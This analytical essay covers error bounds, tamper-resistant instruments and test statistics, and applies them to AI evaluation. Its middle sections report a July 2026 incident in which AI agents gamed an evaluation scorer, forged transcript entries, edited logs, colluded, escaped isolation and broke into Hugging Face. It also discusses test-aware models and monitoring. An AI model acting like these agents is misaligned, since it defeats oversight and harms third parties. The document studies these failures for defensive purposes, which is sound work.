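Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by replaying real prompts with the tools it has in use. This reduces the risk but doesn't produce a strict bound, because the model may notice a difference the testers missed. Behavioural tests alone can't rule out a model that behaves well only in tests, which is an extreme case of a hidden trigger because every input in use is a trigger. Sampling the model's answers in use avoids the problem if the model can't tell which answers people will check, but this bounds only the error rate and comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

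### What a reading lets its user know

Philosophers have studied what people can learn from an instrument whose error can exceed its stated margin. In *Margins and Errors*, Weatherson imagines a scale whose user has carefully checked its accuracy in the place where she uses it. She is justified in believing that an object's mass is within 10 g of the reading, although the scale could occasionally be off by more.

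Suppose the mass is 830 g and the scale, which has a 10 g margin of error, reads 832 g. The user believes that the mass is between 822 and 842 g, which is true and justified. But Weatherson, following Timothy Williamson, argues that she doesn't *know* it. From a perfect reading of 830 g, she could have learned only that the mass was between 820 and 840 g, which leaves 821 g possible. She can't learn more from a slightly wrong reading than from a perfect one, so she can't know that the mass isn't 821 g. Weatherson tentatively concludes that the range she can know extends on each side of the reading by the margin plus the actual error. Here that sum is 12 g, so the range is 820 to 844 g.

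This problem doesn't arise when the bound is strict and the user knows its conditions hold. If the error can't exceed 10 g under those conditions, she can deduce from a reading of 832 g that the mass is between 822 and 842 g. However, she may need a thermometer and a spirit level to check the conditions, and those instruments have margins of error too.

*Epistemology Normalized* (Goodman and Salow, 2022) explains this kind of knowledge by comparing how normal situations are. For example, it is less normal for a scale to be badly wrong than nearly right. On one version of the account, someone who sees a reading can know whatever is true in every situation that fits the reading and is not sufficiently less normal than the actual one.

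Their example is a man whose bathroom scale reads 175.4 pounds. Suppose an extra pound of error makes a situation so much less normal than his actual one that he can know he isn't in it. If the scale is off by half a pound, he knows that his weight is within 1.5 pounds of the reading. If it is off by 3 pounds, he knows only that his weight is within 4 pounds of the reading. The reading is the same in both cases. Even larger errors are still possible, so the account does not derive a strict bound on the scale's error from its usual accuracy.

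An error can be improbable without being abnormal in this sense. *The Normality of Error* compares someone who holds one of 999 lottery tickets with a historian who has carefully researched 999 claims for a book. The historian is justified in believing each claim, but the ticket holder isn't justified in believing that the ticket will lose, even though its chance of winning is only 1 in 999. The risk of drawing misleading prompts for a test suite is more like the chance that the ticket wins. A small δ may therefore justify a decision without letting anyone know that this particular reading is accurate.

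The historian is also justified in believing that the book contains a mistake, because long books usually do. A book without any errors would be abnormal, even though an error in any one claim would be too. A greengrocer who weighs produce 60,000 times a year is in a similar position if the scale has only a rate bound. He may be justified in trusting each reading, but not in believing that all 60,000 were within the margin. A strict bound would justify that belief too, if its conditions held all year.

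### Whether the user must know that conditions are normal

On the normality accounts, someone can learn from a scale without first proving that it works. Goodman and Salow point out that people usually know their scale isn't too unreliable, because others have told them or because they have tested it with standard weights.

Knowing that you know something is harder than knowing it. In an example from *The Normality of Error*, a thermometer reads 75 °F and has a margin of 2.5 degrees. If the temperature is 75 °F, the user knows that it is between 72.5 and 77.5 °F. But for all she knows, it is 77.5 °F, and in that case she would know only that it was between 70 and 80 °F. So she knows the narrower range without knowing that she knows it. In Weatherson's example, each further level of knowledge widens the range by 10 g on both sides. The user knows that the mass is between 820 and 844 g, but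 the narrowest range she knows that she knows is 810 to 854 g.

Philosophers disagree about this result. Goodman and Salow describe a second version of their account in which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, provided that people can always tell from their evidence what that evidence is. They leave open which version is right.

For a shopkeeper's own decisions, it may be enough that the conditions are normal. Someone who publishes a bound for others needs evidence that they are, because the readings can look the same when they aren't. A regulator who tested one of Volkswagen's cars could get the same figures as from a car that wasn't rigged to pass, and had the same reasons to trust them, but still didn't know what the car emitted on the road. When a manufacturer profits from passing a test, someone has to check how the product behaves outside the test, at a time and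 in a way that the manufacturer can't predict.

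## Making the instrument resist tampering

Volkswagen got false results in emissions tests without touching the regulators' equipment, because software in its cars detected the test and cut emissions while it ran. Others falsify results by altering the instrument, what reaches it, the reference it relies on, or the record of its readings. If someone might benefit from false results, anyone stating a bound on the instrument's error has to say who could interfere and how.

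### Why past frequency is a poor guide

People choose to tamper with a scale for the effect it has, and do it more when they gain more from it, whereas heat affects a scale whether or not anyone gains from the error. Suppose inspectors examine 3,000 randomly chosen shop scales of one model, would notice any alteration, and find none. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of all scales of that model are altered. But if someone publishes an easy way to make the model overcharge, the share could be much higher a month later.

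Tampering can also affect many instruments at once, because a flaw in a scale's software lets people alter every scale of that model, whereas a worn part affects only one. They can limit the false readings to the most expensive goods.

The rate can change just as sharply for AI systems. After AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI, which had run the test, measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A low rate in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

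### What a tamper-resistance claim states

Let T be the set of all the actions open to some party, given its access, skill and resources. The reading r and the target quantity q can both depend on the party's action, a, since a customer may simply put more apples on the scale. The instrument resists tampering by that party if

for every w in A and every a in T: |r(w, a) − q(w, a)| ≤ ε.

A strict bound that holds despite tampering is an ordinary strict bound on a larger set of situations, which includes those a party can create with its access, skill and resources. Access is what the party can reach, such as the keypad but not the sensor. Skill is what it knows how to do, and resources are its time, money and tools. A bound that holds against a repairer with a workshop also holds against a shopkeeper who can do only some of the same things, but the reverse may not hold.

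If T contains every possible action, no instrument passes, because someone could replace the whole scale with a look-alike that displays any number they want. A claim that a scale is "tamper-proof" is therefore either false or too vague to check unless it describes T.

Legal metrology does describe T, at least roughly. WELMEC's software guide 7.2 has three levels of protection. The lowest requires no particular defence against deliberate changes. The middle level covers changes made with simple, common tools such as a text editor, and the highest covers changes made with sophisticated tools such as those programmers use to take software apart.

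Averaging over T would defeat the purpose, because the party chooses which action to take.

### Prevention, evidence and response

A locked case prevents tampering, a seal reveals it, and an inspector who takes the scale out of use responds to it. Evidence is often easier to provide than prevention. Let s be 1 if there is a sign of tampering, such as a broken seal, and 0 if there is none. An instrument is tamper-evident if

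for every w in A and every a in T: |r(w, a) − q(w, a)| ≤ ε or s(w, a) = 1.

Tampering can now succeed, but a user who rejects every reading with s = 1 never accepts one with an error above ε. Like the packer's cautious weight threshold, this check is sound but may reject good readings, because seals also break by accident. It also lets anyone who wants to avoid a reading do so by breaking the seal on purpose.

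Evidence of tampering helps only if someone looks at it and acts in time. If a monitor reads a million events a day and its operators take 30 minutes to respond, about 21,000 events pass in the meantime. That may be acceptable if the operators can recheck those events later, but not if a single event could do irreversible harm.

### What needs protection

An instrument can be sealed perfectly and still give false readings if someone swaps the object or the reference.

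| What someone alters | Scale | AI test suite | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the instrument | A hidden thread pulls on the pan | The developer submits a different model from the one it sells | Supervised delivery, checksums |
| The instrument | A repairer changes the software | A model edits the program that grades it | Seals, separation, attestation |
| The reference | Someone files down the standard weight | A model obtains the answer key | A second reference elsewhere, secret answers |
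| The record | A seller deletes an entry from the event log | A model rewrites the log of its actions | Copies that someone else holds |

Seals are the oldest of these protections, and they have done badly in tests. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 94 types of seal, some of them used or being considered for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. They found quick, cheap and simple ways to get past all 94 without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. Better training and inspection procedures would have helped with many of the seals.

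The result shows that an intact seal can't support a strict bound against someone with similar practice. It doesn't show how often people defeat seals in the field, because these were practised specialists. A count of broken seals, such as WELMEC's figure of 1.1 per cent for petrol pumps, doesn't measure tampering either, because it includes accidental breaks and leaves out every seal that someone defeated without visible damage.

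*The Measuring Instruments (Non-Prescribed Instruments) Regulations 2006* required manufacturers to secure any software that affects the measurement and to make it easy to identify. Evidence of a change had to remain available for a reasonable time. The regulations also required that connecting another device not distort the measurement, and that nobody be able to reset the running total on a household meter while it was in use. OIML's document D 31 gives general international requirements for software-controlled instruments.

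The British rules also required an instrument for direct sales to show the result to both parties, so a seller who altered the figure afterwards would contradict what the customer had seen. If nobody could repeat the measurement and one party was normally absent, the instrument had to keep a durable record that identified the transaction.

### Checksums and hardware attestation

An inspector can identify a program by its checksum, a short number computed from the whole file. With a good cryptographic checksum, any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. Some different files must share a checksum, because a 256-bit checksum has only about 10^77 possible values and there are infinitely many possible files. Nobody knows a practical way to find two such files for the checksums now in common use. A matching checksum can therefore support a strict bound only if T excludes parties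 with an unknown method of finding such files or an impossible amount of computing power.

If the instrument computes its own checksum, someone who alters the software can also make it display the original checksum. The inspector needs to get the checksum from something the altered program doesn't control.

Hardware attestation uses a chip in which the manufacturer has put a secret key. When a program starts, the chip computes its checksum, combines it with a random number the inspector has just sent, and signs the result with the key. The inspector verifies the signature using information from the manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old signature.

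In an attested AI audit, a protected part of a computer runs the model on the test questions and runs the program that grades its answers. The chip then signs the score together with checksums of the model, the questions and the grading program. A regulator can confirm which model received which score without seeing the model's weights, and the developer doesn't have to see the questions. The signature identifies the grading program but can't show that it grades correctly.

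Two attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much hardware memory protection and attestation depend on keeping people away from the hardware. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to bypass memory protections on Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker falsely attest that a program was running under protection. Both attacks required physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD had excluded such attacks from their security claims.

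So the manufacturers' claims were not false, but they may not cover an AI audit. A developer being audited often owns the computers or can pay whoever does, and so has the access that the claims exclude. An auditor could instead use a computer in someone else's locked building, but the audit would then depend on locks, guards and seals as well as the chip.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents attacked all four parts of ExploitGym, an evaluation OpenAI was running to test whether a model can exploit software flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in isolated environments with some safeguards off, so that the results would reflect their full ability. But many of them could install software from a shared internal service, and they used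 that service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mainly covers 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the attackers' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

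Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They then kept going because, under the test's published description, a flag counts only if the agent got it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agent got the flag. As METR understands it, the flags alone would have been enough to pass.

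The flags could be derived from public code, so an agent could produce one for a task it had no legitimate way to solve. Such a pass would have been a false positive, even with the scorer's software untouched. A fresh secret value in each run would have prevented agents from deriving the flags this way.

The agents also tried to manipulate the scorer and to replace the target programs with weaker ones. OpenAI confirmed that the agents put an altered program into the shared service under a trusted name, but found no evidence that any test ran it. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, because agents had made one command look like another. All the false entries it saw were small trials. Agents also edited some logs, but according to Greenblatt the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts.

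On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained credentials for the services that store the company's passwords and keys and manage access to its cloud systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the activity targeted automated evaluation systems but did not ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed. METR's findings can't confirm this, because its investigation covered an earlier period.

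The incident shows how easy it is to make T too small. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but as a group they could do things none could do alone. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. An evaluator who assumed each agent would protect its own score would have missed this. On 19 July, agents from another model regained administrator access with keys and code left by earlier agents, so the relevant access included what remained from previous tests.

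### Warnings without a response

OpenAI had evidence of tampering well before July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the same kind of activity, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the shared service failed on 4 July, the security team found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The team took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and allowed cybersecurity evaluations to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

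OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

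OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as a result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. If this works, it will make tampering rarer, but the actions in T remain available to any model that still tries them.

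### Protecting a grader

OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each of prevention, detection and mitigation, because no single control should be assumed fully robust. It also advises companies to keep attacking their own systems with AI agents, since several changes that each look harmless can together create a security gap.

Safeguards against tampering must be independent in a stricter sense than safeguards against accidental faults. If two safeguards each fail by chance once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 uses. But an attacker who can defeat both will do so every time. A second safeguard reduces T only if getting past it takes access or skill that the attacker lacks, so two safeguards behind the same password are little better than one.

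For a test like ExploitGym, this suggests running the scorer on a machine that the agents can't reach and sending it only their final answers, much as Lean's users check untrusted proofs in a separate process. The answers should depend on a secret that stays on that machine. Testers can verify the target program's checksum from outside just before each run, and log each of the agents' actions to a separate recorder as it happens.

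Testers could also include a few tasks that they know are impossible, because a pass on one always means that something is wrong. But such tasks may encourage cheating, since unsolved tasks drove much of the cheating in ExploitGym. They would be safer in a test that lets the model answer "this can't be done" and gives credit for that answer.

### Whether capable AI makes every claim temporary

One objection is that a more capable system will eventually get past any protection. OpenAI's experience in early July supports this, since its repairs held for about a day after testing resumed. The agents also used previously unknown flaws, so no list of known attacks could have described T correctly. A bound that relies on the attacker's limited skill may fail when a more capable model arrives, even if the instrument has not changed.

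Limits on access can last longer. If a recorder receives data over a link that physically can't carry anything back, an agent can't query the recorder or edit its files, however skilled the agent is. But this requires a complete list of the routes between the agent and the recorder. OpenAI's environments were also supposed to be isolated, but the service for installing software turned out to be a route.

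Outside records make tampering even harder to hide. Suppose each entry in a log contains the checksum of the entry before it, and the company sends the latest checksum to an outside party every hour. If someone later changes an old entry, its checksum no longer matches the one in the next entry. Correcting the next entry changes that entry's checksum too, and so on up to the checksum that the outside party already holds. To hide the change, the attacker would also have to alter the outside party's copy or find a different entry with the same checksum.

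Hugging Face's records happened to serve a similar purpose. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own break-in, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. The agents would have had to erase the traces at both companies to hide the connection.

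An outside copy reveals later edits but not entries that were false from the start, like the disguised commands in METR's transcripts. To catch those, the recorder has to observe the action directly rather than rely on the agent's environment to report it. METR could also have missed successful edits, because it did not see a small part of the activity and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. The matching records came a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, early enough to discard the test results but too late to prevent the break-in.

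## Estimating the errors that remain possible

Some errors have no useful strict bound, and a strict bound can fail if its assumptions are false. In both cases, someone has to estimate the probability of failure. Running n tests without a failure only limits that probability to about 3/n, and the probabilities that matter for dangerous failures are often far lower.

### What a clean test supports

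Suppose an instrument errs with an unknown probability p on each use, and testers see no errors in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials the limit is about 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two errors to 6.3/n.

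Here the rate bound δ is 3/n and the confidence shortfall α is 0.05. δ limits how often the instrument errs, while α limits how often the testing procedure gives a false limit. Testers can lower either one by accepting a larger value of the other. From 3,000 error-free trials, they can claim δ = 0.1 per cent with α = 5 per cent, or δ = 1 per cent with α below one in ten trillion.

α is not the chance that a particular instrument is worse than its limit. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models, of which 990 fail on 1 per cent of prompts and 10 never fail. About 49 of the 990 will get through 300 trials without a failure, and so will the 10 perfect ones. Of the models with a clean result, 83 per cent are then slightly worse than the exact limit of 0.994 per cent. The procedure misleads for only 5 per cent of the flawed models, as promised, but flawed models were so common that they still make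 up most of those that pass.

The limit also holds only if the trials resemble actual use, the instrument stays the same and testers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles. Testers must also report every run. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time and its developer runs 14 separate batches of 300 trials, at least one batch has an even chance of having no failures. If the developer publishes only that batch, α is about 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

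### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation, they would need 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 342,000 years, to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand copies running simultaneously would still need 342 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

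Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to extrapolate from the growing time between failures as programmers fix faults, but they showed that this still requires far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But some inputs are hard for every team, and in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing whether joint failures are rare enough takes about as long as testing the combined system, so Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical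 methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, they should give it only about a one-half chance of running for another t hours without failing. Someone who, after a year of testing, is confident that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore have been almost as confident before the testing. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining testing with indirect evidence, such as good engineering practice, supports stronger claims, but not claims as strong as a billion hours without failure.

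### Which harm rates a benchmark can certify

AI evaluations face the same arithmetic with much smaller samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to benchmarks of harmful prompts. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that its harm rate is p and that it is half of p, and calculates how far a clean result shifts the odds between them. The odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

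((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 per cent, a clean result on all of them multiplies the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by about 14. If p is 0.1 per cent, the factor is only 1.3, because a clean result was likely at either rate.

The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of independent prompts needed. The second row shows how many are needed for a model with harm rate p to produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time.

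| Purpose of a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Be less than 5% likely at harm rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. They can therefore provide useful evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred answers, but little about those that occur once in ten thousand. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds by a factor of 2 if the harm occurs in less than about 0.0014 per cent of answers. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because the rates are largely unknown.

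The exact boundary depends on the choice of hypotheses. For example, distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from 0.5 per cent takes about twice as many prompts as distinguishing it from zero. The ordinary upper limit doesn't depend on that choice, and is 0.57 per cent when no harm occurs in 520 prompts. Kaur recommends publishing this limit instead of reporting only that no harm occurred.

Real benchmarks also contain fewer independent trials than prompts, because many prompts are variations on one template. If m prompts share a template and their results have correlation ρ, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

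An error rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure bounds the share of prompts that can produce a bad response. Users receive single responses, and Kaur points out that the published figures aren't enough to work out how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

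Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a list of prompts. Suppose a testing campaign finds harm in 90 per cent of unsafe models and raises an alarm in only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. The same fall would take about 2,200 harmless responses to separate prompts if an unsafe model caused harm on 0.1 per cent of them. If the campaign instead raised an alarm in 85 per cent of acceptable models, the factor would be only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attack reassuring. Testers have to measure the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and count the whole campaign as one trial, because an attacker's later prompts depend on the earlier answers.

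None of this carries over to a different mix of prompts without an assumption about how the two mixes are related. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble a sample of ordinary users' prompts. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

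### A proposal for statistical certification

Regulators require evidence that high-risk AI systems are safe but rarely state an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority should first set δ, the maximum acceptable failure rate, and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then show statistically, at a stated confidence level, that the system's failure rate is below δ. This separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical question of whether a system meets that limit, and it stops developers from choosing δ after seeing the results.

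The RoMA method doesn't need access to the model's internals. For an image classifier, it makes many slightly altered copies of one image and records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold. A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

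By fitting a normal distribution to the scores, RoMA can estimate probabilities smaller than one divided by the number of samples, but this assumes that rare cases follow the same curve as common ones. Suppose one altered image in a million triggers a separate fault. A sample of 10,000 images has a 99 per cent chance of containing no such image, and its scores could pass a test for normality. The fitted curve might then give a failure probability of one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low.

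Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact calculations on small networks in which RoMA's estimates were off by less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate failure rates of several per cent, but it can't validate an estimate of one in a billion. They also acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the normality test when the alterations are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

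The proposal's example, which illustrates the procedure and does not certify a real system, is automatic braking with a target failure rate of δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Hoeffding's inequality alone makes this target unrealistic, because a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if one image counted as an hour of driving and every measured failure probability were zero. Counting independent trials without a failure would take 4.6 billion trials. The proposal is more promising for an authority that can accept a failure rate of one in a thousand.

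### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests, is trying to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding the catastrophe by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

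This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore wants an algorithm that works out such relationships from the network's structure instead of assuming them.

Small probabilities matter because a rare failure can become common when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a fake newspaper from 2032 that convinces the model. But they could generate newspapers with random details, a tiny share of which would be convincing, and estimate the probability of failure without finding a convincing one.

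Hilton's team tested several methods on language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model preferring a particular, pre-chosen word as its next word, an event with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about the computation of 100,000 model runs. The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more common and then gives each a lower weight to correct for this. ARC's methods, which are based on the model's internal activity, did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered inputs miss one of the ways the event happens, because nothing in the sample then shows that the estimate is too low.

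ARC had more success with networks whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of a network's activity changes from layer to layer. They describe the distribution by its averages, correlations and further terms, called cumulants, that measure departures from a normal distribution. With n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, their best method needs computation proportional to n/ε² for a typical error of ε, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε.

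The method was also tested on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it had a typical error below 30 per cent for probabilities near one in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below one in 5,695. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million. These errors are averages over many random networks, so they don't strictly bound the error for any one network.

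The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. In estimating average outputs, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but its most detailed version did worse than sampling with eight. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the average activity in random networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's informal digest of the first phase, reports that one new entry cut the mean squared error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent at layer 32. That error was still about eight times as large as the error from running the network on a carefully arranged set of inputs. The contest did not test rare events, but the result suggests that sampling remains hard to beat in deep networks.

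Training is the larger obstacle, because trained weights have structure that random weights lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step and has spent very little time on real-world inputs. ARC's executive director calls its programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

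Critics also object that ARC's theorems fix the distribution of inputs in advance. Someone who knows more than the testers about where a model will run could hide a failure that those inputs never trigger. When a member of his audience raised a similar doubt, Hilton answered that people must think of plausible situations for any training against bad cases. A good estimator would let them describe these situations less exactly, but it would still miss failures with zero probability under every distribution they tried. ARC's work is therefore a possible way to lower δ for a given distribution, so far only for small or random networks.

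### When the argument itself is wrong

A very low probability of error is only as credible as the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg split the probability of a disaster, X, according to whether the argument that X is unlikely is sound. The same split works for an instrument, with A as the assumptions behind its bound:

P(error) = P(error | A holds) × P(A holds) + P(error | A fails) × P(A fails).

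Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious flaw, in which case the actual risk is 1 per cent. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't reduce this risk. Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth. They distinguished mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculation.

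The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, made a mistake of this sort. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed that this assumption was wrong.

For an instrument with a strict bound, the first term of the formula is zero. Suppose its assumptions fail in 1 per cent of uses, and a fifth of those uses produce an error above ε. The instrument then errs in

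0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent of uses. Another instrument has no strict bound but has passed 3,000 independent clean trials in ordinary use, which support a limit of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a user who makes separate readings and can repair the occasional mistake, the second instrument is the better choice. The first would overtake it if regular inspections cut the failure of its assumptions from 1 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

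The share of assumption failures that cause a large error, here a fifth, is often harder to estimate than the 1 per cent rate at which the assumptions fail. Inspectors can count tilted counters and broken seals, but someone has to compare readings with a reference to find out how often these problems cause a large error. Without such data, it is safer to assume that they always do, and use 1 instead of 0.2. Testing the strict instrument 3,000 times in a laboratory doesn't help if the laboratory keeps the counter level and the seal intact, because those trials never include a tilted counter or a broken seal. The trials have to take place in ordinary use, where the assumptions fail as often as they normally do.

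The chance of seeing any errors also depends on whether the assumptions fail in individual uses or in all of them. If they fail separately in 1 per cent of uses, a user who uses the strict instrument 1,000 times can expect two errors on average and has an 86 per cent chance of at least one. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that the instrument was faulty from the start, the average is still two errors, but the user has a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of about 200. A long run without errors can make the second kind of failure less plausible.

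### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby use this kind of doubt in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe, such as a reactor with two devices that can each shut it down. Channel A is complicated and fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple enough for engineers to hope that it has no faults, and p_B is the probability that it has any.

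The system is unsafe only when both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The last step needs an independence argument. Whether B has a fault is settled before the demand arrives and is the same for every demand. If p_A and p_B are known, seeing A fail on one randomly chosen demand therefore gives no further information about whether B has a fault. It may give information about whether B fails on that demand, since a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B. So it is safe to multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has a fault, but not by B's failure rate.

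With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 failure-free trials of the whole system, while 3,000 failure-free trials of A are enough to support p_A = 0.001. If B were known to be imperfect and failed on 1 per cent of demands, those demands might include every one on which A fails, and the system could fail on one demand in 1,000.

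In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood the same requirement when they assessed both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that a shared mistake makes both assessments worthless, which gives a bound of C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. If C is one in 10,000, the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00011. About 90% of that comes from the possible shared mistake, so testing A more would barely reduce the bound.

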